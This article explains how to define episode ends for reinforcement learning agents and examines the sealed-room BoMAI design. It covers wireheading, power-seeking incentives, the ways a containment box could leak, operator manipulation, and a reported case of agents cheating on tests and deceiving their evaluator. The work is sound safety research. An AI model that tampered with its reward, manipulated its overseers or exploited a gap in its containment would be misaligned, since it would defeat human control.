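# Specifying where an episode ends for an AI agent in the physical world

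## Episodes, rewards and agents that are part of the world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The program is called the agent, everything it interacts with is its environment, and the score is the reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has observed so far, and learning means changing the policy to get more reward. Engineers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion. A robot that collects empty cans might get one point per can and lose three whenever its battery runs flat.

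Some tasks divide naturally into parts, such as games of chess or trips through a maze, and practitioners call each part an episode. In the usual account, an episode ends in a terminal state, the environment returns to a starting position, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one went. Other tasks, such as controlling an industrial process, have no natural end. For these, practitioners usually discount future rewards, reducing a reward's weight by a fixed factor for each step of delay.

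### The return of an episode

A convenient notation comes from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They number episodes by $i$ and the steps within an episode by $j$, which runs from 0 to $m-1$, so every episode has $m$ steps. At step $(i,j)$ the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward $r_{(i,j)}$ between 0 and 1. The return of episode $i$ is the plain sum of its rewards:

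$$G_i = r_{(i,0)} + r_{(i,1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)}$$

Since the agent cannot know its future rewards, it maximizes the expected value of those still to come in the episode. At step $j$, under policy $\pi$ and a world-model $\nu$ (the agent's hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards), that value is

$$V_\nu^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\left[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')} \,\Big|\, h_{<(i,j)}\right]$$

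where $h_{<(i,j)}$ is the history of everything the agent has done and received up to that point. The history covers all earlier episodes, while the sum covers only the present one. An agent of this kind can use what it learned in episodes 1 to 500 to do well in episode 501, and it gives no weight at all to episode 502.

### Why a long horizon can make power worth having

An agent that maximizes reward can either do the task its designers want to reward or take control of whatever produces the reward. Cohen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an agent that had taken over the world and neutralized everyone able to interfere could set its own reward to the maximum for the rest of its lifetime.

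Whether such a takeover yields more reward than honest work depends on how many steps the agent sums reward over. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 per step, and that gaining control of the reward takes $k$ steps with no reward and yields 1 per step afterwards. Over a horizon of $m$ steps, work earns $0.6m$ and the takeover earns $m-k$, so the takeover earns more once $m$ exceeds $2.5k$. If the takeover needs 15 steps, work earns more over a horizon of 20 steps (12 against 5), but the takeover earns more over 1,000 steps (985 against 600).

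*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the reward comes from an implemented reward function, a computer program that turns information about the state of the world into a number, and that the agent may gain by altering the program's source code or output. Such interference is also called wireheading, after experiments in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centers of rats. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking that needs its own remedy. Most reward hacking exploits a badly chosen measure that works as built, so designers can respond with a better measure. To prevent wireheading, they need an architecture in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

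More experience would not necessarily steer the agent away from this. Suppose people send a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, and leave the agent to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) find in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can refute that conclusion.

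*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the connection between horizon and power. It defines the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an agent could collect from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left branch leads to one place to settle and the right branch leads to several. For every assignment of rewards that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left place and a matching place on the right produces an assignment that makes right better, so right is optimal at least as often as left. Shutdown offers only one place to settle, a single state with no exit, so agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid it.

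The optimal choice depends heavily on the discount rate. At a rate of zero, the agent compares only the rewards of the states one step away, and if those rewards come from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be optimal. The result about shutdown applies when the rate is 1. For rates close to 1, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. These claims are about optimal behavior in finite, fully observable environments, a setting quite different from that of a trained system in an office or a kitchen.

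Philosophers dispute how much follows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent may find something useful without doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also values the welfare of others and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that agents would go that far. This objection is weaker for the agent defined above, which maximizes one number and has no other values to weigh against it, though real systems may not closely resemble that agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power serves most goals, but also proves that many options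 cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. He argues that the idea has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Limits on an episode would matter most for those agents.

Evidence from existing systems is suggestive but uneven in quality. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies against eight properties that threat models link to loss of control. They rated reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The rating rests on two studies, whose findings include models that went from gaming a task in simple ways to tampering with their reward, at low rates. The assessment covers only systems available by mid-2025. In the following year, according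 to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests and tried to trick the automated system evaluating their answers.

### Limiting the agent to one episode

If the incentive comes from the length of the sum, a designer can try to shorten the sum. A myopic agent chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode, but it can still plan. A chess program trained to win games may give up its queen for a mate twenty moves later, but it will not give up a pawn to improve its chances in the next game. Some researchers use "myopic" more narrowly. *MONA* (2025), for example, describes a training method that optimizes each action only for its immediate reward, so foresight has to come from the people or systems that approve the action. The proposals discussed here allow planning within an episode but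 not beyond it.

Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to a computer in a sealed room, where opening the door ends the episode. Their agent cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received every reward it is trying to maximize. Power over the outside world would therefore come too late to increase its reward. They call an agent unambitious if it has no incentive to gain such power.

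A short episode would not achieve this by itself. In the example where honest work earns 0.6 per step, a takeover that needs only 5 steps beats working even within a 20-step episode (15 against 12). In the sealed-room argument, people are protected because the agent's total reward is fixed before anything it does outside the room can add to it. Discounting does not give the same guarantee as an episode boundary, past which rewards have exactly zero weight. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps ahead keeps about 0.6 percent of its value, and an agent that maximizes reward will act on a gain of that size if nothing outweighs it.

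The argument therefore depends on how well the episode's boundary is specified. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne list myopia among recent approaches to the tampering problem, along with imitation learning, risk aversion and others, and they have concerns about all of them. The obvious worry about myopia is that "the current episode" has to refer to something in the physical world, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning simply assumes that it does.

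### Outside the world and inside it

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to explain the assumptions behind the mathematics. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change, with no screen or controller to mark where she stops and the world starts. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can reason about and modify herself, and events can modify her too. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded and agents like Alexei dualistic.

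AIXI, the best-known theory of an ideal reinforcement learner, treats the agent as separate from its environment. Introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, AIXI weighs every computable environment that fits its experience and plans for the highest expected reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. They also review attempts to fix this. They think highly of reflective AIXI, which can reason about environments as powerful as itself, but it still assumes unlimited computation. In the most radical version, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter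 doubt its value as a theory of intelligence. Their own variant predicts the agent's actions and observations together, as one sequence. For some adversarially chosen sequences of actions, it fails to learn even an environment that only sends each action back. There is currently no settled theory of embedded agents on which to base a definition of an episode.

The rules of Alexei's game determine when it ends, and no sequence of button presses can change that. Reinforcement learning usually treats the computation of rewards as external to the agent too, because the agent must not be able to change it at will. In a physical machine, someone has to enforce this separation. The step counter is a register in a computer, the clock is a component on a circuit board, and the reward is a pattern of charge in a memory cell. A person with a screwdriver can reach that cell, and so can an agent that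 persuades such a person. Cohen and colleagues first describe the rewards of a finished episode as set in stone, then correct this to "set in silicon", acknowledging that their own design has this physical weakness.

### What "the episode ends" can mean

"The end of an episode" can refer to at least three different events. The first is when recording stops, after the last action, observation and reward are added to the agent's history. The second is when later rewards stop counting toward the sum that the agent maximizes. The third is when the environment resets to a starting state that is unaffected by what the agent did.

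When a simulated chess game reaches checkmate, a few lines of code add the last move to the record, give a reward of 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and reset the board. The final position then exists only in the record. Theorists sometimes represent the end of such a game as a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward forever. This is harmless because nothing from that game continues in the simulator after it ends.

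Now suppose a robot washes dishes in a real kitchen. Its engineers have fixed the episode at 600 steps, one per second, and the owner scores the result. At step 600 the software saves a last camera image and stops recording, but the robot has left the tap running. Two hours later the owner comes home, looks over the plates and enters a score, which the training software adds to the episode that supposedly finished at step 600. By then the sink has overflowed. The owner can mop the floor, but the boards have swollen and the downstairs neighbor's ceiling is stained. The next episode starts in the damaged kitchen.

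The two-hour gap between the last recording and the score changes what the robot has reason to do, because its actions can affect its reward through anything that might sway the owner's judgment during those hours. A robot that plans well enough could gain by putting a cracked plate at the bottom of the stack, and a more capable one could gain by arranging for a message to reach the owner on the way home. Engineers would be wrong to assume that the robot's planning stops at step 600. If they closed the gap by fixing the score at step 600 but left the cameras on overnight for a safety review, recording would continue after the reward was settled.

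The missing reset causes a different problem, because if no later reward counts, the robot has no reason to cause or prevent a flood in the flat. The flood is a side effect, a consequence that the robot did not choose its actions to bring about. Myopia removes the incentive to control what happens after the episode ends, but it does not make the robot careful. If closing the tap takes a step that the robot could use for another plate, the tap stays open. The damage also changes how much reward the robot can earn the next day, which matters if training links one episode to the next.

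In the kitchen, a designer could define the end of the episode as the 600th tick of a clock, the last image on the disk, the moment the owner presses "enter", or the tap being closed and the floor dry. The choice would make no difference in chess, but in the kitchen each option gives the robot different things worth controlling, and some let it affect the end itself. Which physical fact should count as the end of an episode, and what must be true of that fact for the safety argument to hold?

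## A sealed room whose opening door ends the episode

In Cohen and colleagues' design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an episode ends when the door of a sealed room opens. The design consists of an algorithm, which learns about the world and plans for reward within one episode, and a setup, which is the physical surroundings of the computer that runs the algorithm. Nobody could run the algorithm as written, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. But engineers could in principle build the room around any agent that maximizes reward within an episode, which is all the informal argument for safety requires of the agent.

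### How an episode runs

An operator enters a room with a single door and starts the episode, and the door locks. At each timestep, the agent's action is a text string of limited length, which appears on a screen. The operator reads it, then enters a reply as the agent's observation and a number between 0 and 1 as its reward. The computer has no connection to the outside world and runs a formally verified operating system, one mathematically proven to meet its specification. While the door is closed, no information can leave the room.

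The operator can press a button at any time to leave. Before the door opens, the software completes the episode by filling every remaining timestep with an empty observation and a reward of zero. Suppose an episode has 30 timesteps, and the operator gives a reward of 0.7 at each of the first 20 and then presses the button. The software adds ten zeros, and the return is 14. If nobody presses the button, a time limit ends the episode. The next episode begins when an operator comes in and starts it.

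Recording therefore stops, and later rewards stop counting, before anyone can leave the room. This closes the two-hour gap that caused trouble for the dishwashing robot. However, BoMAI does not reset the world between episodes. The operator goes home, the world keeps changing, and the next episode starts from whatever state the world is in by then. Because rewards are zero after the door opens, the agent also has a reason to delay the door's opening, a problem that belongs with boundaries defined over observations.

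Cohen and colleagues do not count the operator as a safety measure. An automatic scorer could replace the operator for simple tasks, but judging an argument or a research proposal requires a person. Cohen gave an example in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, his 2019 forum post about a draft of the paper. A machine could read the agent's text as a sequence of amino acids, make the protein, measure how it behaves and set the reward based on the result. He noted that the room's walls would need to be examined again if such equipment were inside.

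In some episodes another person, the mentor, chooses the agent's actions. A learner has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they do, and BoMAI leaves this exploration to the mentor, whom it consults less often as it has less to learn. Cohen explained in the same discussion that he did not let the agent explore for itself because an insatiably curious agent would have to try killing everyone to check whether that produced a high reward.

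### Why power outside the room would come too late

The argument for safety has three premises, which can be called myopia, containment and timing:

1. Myopia: the agent chooses its actions only to maximize the reward of the current episode.
2. Containment: the agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. Timing: by then, the agent has already received all the rewards of that episode.

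If all of these conditions hold, power outside the room is useless to the agent. Let $t_1$ be the moment when the software records the last reward and $t_2$ the later moment when the door opens. The return $G_i$ stops changing at $t_1$, and anything the agent causes outside happens after $t_2$. Since effects do not come before their causes, nothing the operator does after leaving can change $G_i$, even seizing a government. The agent may still want power, but only within the room, where the operator and the means of entering rewards are.

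Each premise can fail separately. Myopia fails if training rewards the agent for sacrificing reward in one episode to gain more in a later one. It also fails if the agent explores for itself, because it is then acting to learn instead of to earn reward. Containment fails if the agent's influence gets through the walls during the episode. Timing fails if someone can alter the stored rewards after the door opens.

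The conclusion also does not rule out side effects. An operator could still leave the room with ideas that do great damage. Cohen and colleagues also distinguish between outside power being useless to the agent and the agent believing that it is useless. An agent that mistakenly expected to benefit from outside power would pursue it. Their convergence theorem concerns what the agent eventually believes, and it assumes that the room really is sealed.

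One reader of the forum post asked Cohen to state more clearly that the sealed room is a requirement and not an assumption. Closing an ordinary office door does not stop information from leaving. Someone has to find and block every other way out, and must assume while doing so that the agent has already won over the operator. The detailed design of the box follows that advice and treats the operator as a possible adversary.

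### The glass chamber and its walls

Cohen and colleagues think that a nation or a large company could afford their box. The operator sits in a glass chamber. A near-vacuum surrounds the chamber, followed by a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that blocks electromagnetic radiation. Every layer has an airtight door. The computer sits in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the machine. The operator types by blocking laser beams that pass through the chamber.

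One of these beams serves as the door button. When the operator blocks it, the episode ends, the near-vacuums fill with air and the doors unlock. Until then, pressure sensors monitor both vacuum layers. If the pressure rises in either, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues judge the operator's job to be much less hazardous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. An operator who broke the glass would in a sense send a signal, because people nearby would notice the explosion, but the agent's record of rewards would be gone.

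The glass chamber contains only a person and some clothes, although in the forum discussion Cohen was also willing to allow an oxygen tank and perhaps some ice for cooling. With so little inside, the designers do not have to trust the operator's intentions and can reason from the limits of a human body. They make three assumptions about physics:

- Information can cross space only by matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
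- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only a body and clothes.
- The operator cannot control the emission from their body of any massive particles that pass through glass.

Given these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues argue that engineers can prevent the operator from sending more than X bits to the outside world during an episode. They do not choose a value for X. This aim is weaker than the containment premise, which allows no influence. With X bits, an operator can choose among $2^X$ different messages, but this does not limit the effects a message can have. A single bit is enough to say "yes" to someone waiting for an answer. How large X can safely be depends on what people and machines outside are prepared to do when they receive a message.

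Vibration is the hardest channel to close. Unless the box is in orbit, at least one solid support has to cross the vacuum layers to hold up the chamber, and sound travels well through solids. The designers first work out the limits of what the operator could send. A human body can produce only so much energy in one episode, and the assumption about nuclear reactions rules out anything vastly greater. Very low frequencies cannot carry much information in the time available, and the operator lacks the energy to produce very high ones, so only a finite band of frequencies has to be blocked.

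The design then divides the support into two parts. In the part next to the glass, equipment would measure each vibration and produce an opposite one further along to cancel it. Cancellation could be perfect in a rod with no thickness, but a real support vibrates unevenly across its width, so long, narrow sections between rounds of cancellation would smooth out the differences. The part next to the concrete would add random vibration across the same band, strong enough to mask any remaining signal.

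A standard formula from information theory shows how much this could achieve. If a channel has bandwidth $B$ and stays open for time $T$, and the signal has power $S$ against random (Gaussian) noise of power $N$, the number of bits that can reliably get through is at most about

$$X = T B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

In a one-hour episode with a band 1,000 hertz wide, up to about 5,200 bits can get through if the noise is a thousand times as strong as the signal, enough for a short letter. If the noise is a million times as strong, the limit falls to about 5 bits. More noise lowers the limit further but never brings it to zero, which is a good reason to aim for a small X instead of perfect silence.

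The other channels are more exotic. The Faraday cage blocks electromagnetic radiation at the relevant frequencies, and matter cannot leave the chamber without making a hole and setting off the pressure sensors. Some particles pass through the whole structure anyway, and the operator's body stops a few of them, so in theory an outside detector could register the operator's movements. But a typical person stops about one neutrino every few years, and a layer of lead would stop muons. Gravitational waves from a moving person are far too weak to detect with any known material. Cohen and colleagues regard these possibilities as distractions from the problem of vibration. They also say they have not rigorously solved the engineering of the support, which is the most difficult component, so the design is still a sketch.

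### Channels that nobody knows about

The list of ways in which information can cross space may be incomplete, a possibility Cohen considered in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. If people discovered a new channel, they could shut BoMAI down or modify the room. If BoMAI discovered it first, nobody outside could detect the signals, because nobody would know they existed.

One commenter called the engineering "pretty thorough" but still would not trust the box with a superintelligent system. The commenter objected that an unknown channel does not need a human listener, since it might move matter directly or feed into some other channel. Cohen agreed that his point about detection had been hasty. He still thought it unlikely that other forms of transmission are physically possible, and quite unlikely that a person or computer in isolation could produce them.

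The commenter thought it a bad idea to try to outsmart a superintelligence at all, and considered a system unsafe unless it would be safe with any amount of power. Cohen replied that relying on a proof that something is physically impossible does not feel like trying to outsmart anyone. The commenter answered that such a proof holds only within a model of physics, and that a superintelligence may well understand physics better than its designers do. Cohen accepted this and restated his claim as a probability. He thought it extremely unlikely that a person or an isolated computer, given reasonable limits on the total energy and power available to them, could transmit information by any unlisted means.

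The energy limit makes this reply fairly strong on physics, since scientists have studied matter at the energies of a human body far more thoroughly than matter under extreme conditions. The reply is weaker on ordinary construction mistakes, because a poor weld or a faulty sensor could make the box fail even if the list of channels were complete.

### Whether an agent with no reason to leave needs a secure box

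The same commenter argued that either the AI does not want to get out, so the box does not need to be secure, or it cannot get out, so the AI does not need to be safe (though it will not be very useful). BoMAI seemed not to want to get out as long as manipulating the operator is easier than escaping, so the commenter concluded that the box did not have to be perfect.

Cohen answered in another thread of the discussion that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world "if and only if the box is secure". The agent has no built-in preference for staying inside, and it would have a reason to exploit a leak that made outside power useful during the episode.

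Cohen's answer also explains why BoMAI does not fit neatly into an older classification. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which tries to give it goals that serve human interests. BoMAI's walls limit what the agent can do, which removes its reason to seek power outside even if it shares no human goals.

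The agent would gain from a leak only if someone or something outside acted on the message and then affected the agent's reward before the episode ended. Cohen and colleagues included a time limit only to keep an episode from lasting forever, but the limit also leaves less time for this to happen.

The earlier comparison of honest work with a takeover, with a chance of failure added, shows where the commenter has a point. Suppose that the agent's best plan inside the room earns an average reward of $v$ per step over $m$ steps. A plan that uses a leak earns nothing for the first $k$ steps. It then earns 1 per step if it succeeds, which happens with probability $p$, and nothing if it fails. An agent that maximizes expected reward uses the leak only if

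$$p\,(m-k) > v\,m$$

With $m = 100$, $k = 20$ and $v = 0.6$, the plan is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 75 percent. With $v = 0.9$, it is not worth trying even if success is certain, because it would earn 80 and staying inside would earn 90. A slightly leaky box could therefore be good enough for an agent that earns high rewards inside it.

However, $v$ depends on how easily the operator gives high rewards. The commenter described this as a direct trade-off between safety and capability. If the operators are strict and hard to manipulate, the agent has to do better work for its reward, but other routes to reward become more attractive. If strictness lowers $v$ to 0.3, a 37.5 percent chance of success is enough to make the leak worth using, so a room with stricter operators needs stronger walls.

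Operators might promise the agent a high reward for modest work, but Cohen did not think this promise would make a leaky box safe. The commenter had also mentioned that it could fail because an agent 99.98 percent certain of the maximum reward could still gain by raising that certainty to 99.99 percent.

Another reader wondered whether the box had to work, or whether the agent only had to believe that it did. A false belief would remove the incentive while it lasted. But BoMAI keeps revising its world-model to fit its experience, so safety would depend on it never finding evidence of the leak.

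### Earlier proposals for confined AI

BoMAI draws on earlier work on question-answering systems. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and find that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Oracle AI*, they discuss physical security, or "boxing", and psychological weaknesses that an oracle could exploit in its questioners. They recommend physical controls in every case but do not think they are enough.

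An ordinary oracle's answers go straight to people who are free to act on them. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) reports that this weakness has shown up in informal role-playing experiments, in which one person plays the oracle and tries to persuade another to release it. The people playing the oracle succeeded surprisingly often. Cohen thinks these experiments have shaped many people's intuitions about boxing, but argues that the AI in them is not really boxed, since it has an information channel to the outside world. BoMAI's setup puts the person who reads the answers inside the box with the AI.

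The 2017 paper also differs in modeling an oracle that gets the highest possible reward for escaping. It assumes that at least one of the oracle's available answers would eventually lead to its release, and the aim is to make the oracle safe and useful anyway. Cohen and colleagues instead try to remove the reward for escaping. Their approach works without restricting the agent to a few harmless answers, but if the walls failed, the incentive to escape could return.

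Most later assessments express caution about confinement. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* argues from the theory of computation that total containment is impossible because it would require predicting what an arbitrarily complex program will do. BoMAI partly avoids this argument, since its walls are supposed to hold whatever the program does. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says boxing may be infeasible for a highly intelligent system but could be useful for more limited ones. It also describes a cryptographic box, which runs the system in encrypted form and keeps its outputs unreadable until a person with the key decrypts them. A reader of Cohen's post suggested adding one to BoMAI. Encryption would help ensure that the text on the screen was the agent's only output, but the operator would still have to read that text.

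More recent writing is still generally skeptical of confinement. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists manipulation of human overseers among its weaknesses and reports that researchers do not consider it an ideal long-term solution. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* traces the traditional skepticism to the worry that a superintelligence will have strategies too varied and sophisticated for people to anticipate or recognize. This worry is most serious for a system that is looking for a way out. BoMAI should have no reason to look for one, but only if the room is secure enough.

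*An AI-in-a-box success model*, a forum post more hopeful about oracles, also combines confinement with myopia. Its author thinks it is promising to build oracles from agents that care only about the current question and answer, because such agents should not engage in long-range persuasion and manipulation.

A commenter on Cohen's post raised a more practical objection, predicting that the system's owners would have a strong incentive to disable the safety measures and run it continuously in the real world. The commenter was thinking of rivals, such as competing countries, that might each take more risks to get ahead. Cohen replied that operators who expected humanity to be wiped out without the safety measures would keep them, and that his algorithm did not add to whatever temptation already existed. The sealed room cannot prevent owners from choosing to run the system without it.

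### Other agents in the same room

The room can also hold agents with different objectives, such as the two AI systems in AI safety via debate. In this proposal, the systems argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and a person decides between them. One system receives a reward if the person answers "yes", the other if the answer is "no". Cohen said on the forum that such debaters would not be free of outside ambitions, because either could gain by getting the operator to create another AI that takes over the world, replaces the operator and settles the debate in that debater's favor.

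In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) place two debating systems and the operator who judges them in a sealed room. Both systems lose if the door opens before the debate is over. The second debater is there to expose false arguments, since a single BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing whether or not it is right.

The same paper describes an agent that receives no reward from the operator and tries to improve the operator's predictions. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability $c$ that it will happen. The score is $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it does not. If the agent raises the operator's estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 for an event that happens, the score rises from about −0.69 to −0.11, using natural logarithms.

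This version gives up the timing premise, because the event may be settled long after the operator has left the room. An agent with outside power might then make the event turn out as the operator predicted. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by restricting the agent's world-model. The agent learns from a log of settled events and predicts how the log will continue. It does not model the log as depending on its own actions, so it does not expect to be able to rig the results. The operator's estimate does depend on the agent's actions, so the agent still needs walls. Without them, it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with something better at prediction.

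## What the human operator carries out of the room

The operator stays in the sealed room only until the episode ends. After hours of reading the agent's text, they can then talk to anyone, and nothing in the design limits what happens next. Closing this channel would make the system useless, because any benefit depends on the agent's words changing what the operator does outside. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen imagined an eminent cancer researcher who enters the room to ask for a research proposal, leaves to test it and, if it fails, returns better able to judge the next one. Cohen conceded that nobody can rule out side effects from events in the box, "since these side effects are the only reason it's useful".

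Replacing the operator with an automatic scorer would not close the channel, because somebody eventually has to read the result. It would only stop the reader's reaction from affecting the reward. That idea belongs with boundaries defined over causal paths.

### How much an operator can remember

The glass chamber contains no paper and no memory stick, so the agent's words can leave only in the operator's memory. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews most of a century of measurements by psychologists and neuroscientists and puts human information throughput at about 10 bits per second. This figure counts only differences that matter to the task, so for a typist it includes which keys are pressed but not how hard. A fast typist produces about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10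 bits per second.

For a two-hour episode, the total is

$$10 \text{ bits/s} \times 7{,}200 \text{ s} = 72{,}000 \text{ bits} = 9{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or 9 kilobytes. At one bit per character, this corresponds to about 14,000 words of ordinary English. Few people could recite that much after one reading, so the figure is generous. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated what stays in long-term memory by combining measured rates of input with measured rates of loss. His estimates for a normal adult ranged around $10^9$ bits. Spread over 50 years of 16-hour waking days, that is about 1 bit per second. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* prefers this method to counting the connections between brain cells, since the brain is highly redundant and a connection may add nothing to memory.

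The table applies several rates to a two-hour episode. All but the first come from Zheng and Meister.

| Activity | Bits per second | Total in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term retention, averaged from Landauer's estimate | about 1 | 0.9 kilobytes |
| Memorizing binary digits (record holder) | 4.9 | 4.4 kilobytes |
| Typical human throughput | 10 | 9 kilobytes |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards (record holder) | 17.7 | 16 kilobytes |
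| Reading English | 28–45 | 25–41 kilobytes |

Reading is the fastest, but a reader does not have to reproduce the text afterwards. The record for memorizing cards was set with less than 13 seconds of study, and nobody could keep up that pace for two hours.

Even the lowest of these totals is far larger than what leaks through the walls. In the earlier example of a support that masks vibrations with noise a million times as strong as the signal, about 5 bits could escape in an hour. After the same hour, the operator could carry out 36,000 bits at the typical rate, or 3,600 at the rate derived from Landauer.

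The estimate rules out some dangers. A neural network with a billion parameters of 8 bits each contains 8 billion bits, and memorizing it at 10 bits per second would take about 25 years, even without sleep. An operator therefore cannot carry out a copy of a large AI system in memory, but could easily remember a short program, a chemical recipe or a telephone number.

The number of bits an operator learns is almost no guide to the harm an idea can do. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the 10-bit rate as the speed at which a person can remove uncertainty about the outcome of a given task. The rate measures how fast people choose among possibilities, not how much each choice matters. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens that researchers raised among vertical black and white stripes. The kittens' visual cortex partly reorganized to suit these surroundings, but by the same arithmetic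 they had learned only about 2 bits, because the stripes narrowed the range of angles they saw from 180 degrees to about 40. An operator who leaves convinced of a claim that seemed as likely false as true that morning has gained one bit, and the agent chooses which 72,000 bits the operator reads.

### An idea that leaves with the operator

Wei Dai won a $40 prize from Cohen for describing a plausible dangerous side effect of the design in Cohen and colleagues' paper. The agent earns more reward if the operator becomes more generous. Dai worried less about hypnosis than about an agent that gives answers so insightful that the operator keeps asking for more, or that talks the operator into a worldview in which the agent deserves the highest reward. The operator might afterwards want to share this worldview with everyone. Dai thought it more than 90 percent likely that hypnosis or something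 like this would be the agent's best way to earn reward if episodes and answers were long enough, and suggested limiting the length of both.

A separate forum post, *How BoMAI Might fail*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what can leave the box. Only a person and some clothes can, so the most dangerous thing to come out is probably an idea. The post's example is a very convincing argument that humans should do whatever AIs want. This argument gets the agent its reward inside the room and could then go viral outside, although the agent would gain nothing from that.

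Cohen compared the worry to asking whether the first nuclear reaction might ignite the air. People were right to ask, since the reaction would create temperatures without precedent in the atmosphere. He thought the worry about the operator was reasonable too, because a generally intelligent system would probably produce mental states without precedent. But the agent would not select the operator's state of mind for its effects outside the room. By default, Cohen expected surprising things to happen under optimization pressure, meaning a search that favors plans because they lead to some result, and not to happen without it. He thought it plausible that the agent would make its operator devoted to it, but most people with an unusual motive cannot take over the world, and the agent has no incentive to teach the operator how.

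Dai had a slower disaster in mind. A good future may require people, or their successors, to answer some hard moral and philosophical questions correctly, and a bad but extremely persuasive set of ideas could permanently prevent that. Cohen suggested using history to judge how surprising this would be. He did not think Christianity had spread virulently enough, or ruled out a satisfactory future to a great enough extent, to count as an example. Dai and Cohen agreed that a superintelligence trying to spread ruinous values would probably succeed, but disagreed about how likely this was to happen by accident.

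### Side effects and effects the agent seeks

One way to tell a side effect from an effect the agent seeks is to imagine blocking the effect and ask whether the agent would act differently. If it expected every idea to be lost when the episode ended, an agent with plans for the outside world would choose different words. BoMAI would choose the same ones, provided its world-model is right, because what happens to an idea outside the room doesn't affect its return.

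An agent that seeks a disaster can be far more likely to cause it than an agent that is indifferent to it. If 1,000 ways of winning over the operator worked equally well in the room, but one would be disastrous if it got out, an agent that sought the disaster would choose that one every time, while an indifferent agent choosing at random would choose it on average once in a thousand episodes.

That calculation assumes that success in the room is unrelated to harm outside, and this assumption is the weakest point in Cohen's reply. An argument that persuades a skeptical operator may well persuade the operator's friends. Cohen described the topic as outside effects that correlate with what helps the agent inside, and he counted technological progress among them because operators like good ideas, which are also useful elsewhere. The same correlation could make the arguments the agent chooses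 more likely to spread than arguments chosen at random.

The operator also complicates the claim that nothing optimizes for outside effects. An operator who leaves the room wanting to spread a doctrine will plan, adapt to resistance and look for better audiences. This person has only human abilities, which supports Cohen's point about takeovers, but is pursuing outside effects deliberately, whereas a sink overflows by accident.

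Still, it is easier to design precautions against side effects than against effects the agent intends. If operators had to spend two weeks in quarantine while colleagues questioned them, an agent with goals outside the room would prepare them for the questions. BoMAI would have no reason to, because the quarantine would begin after its last reward.

### A second operator, and the cost of trying again

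Cohen proposed an extra safeguard in case an operator came out hypnotized. Builders could divide the room in half, with one operator talking to the agent and a second watching the first for signs of hypnosis or attempts to communicate across the divide. The second operator's only power would be to end the episode immediately.

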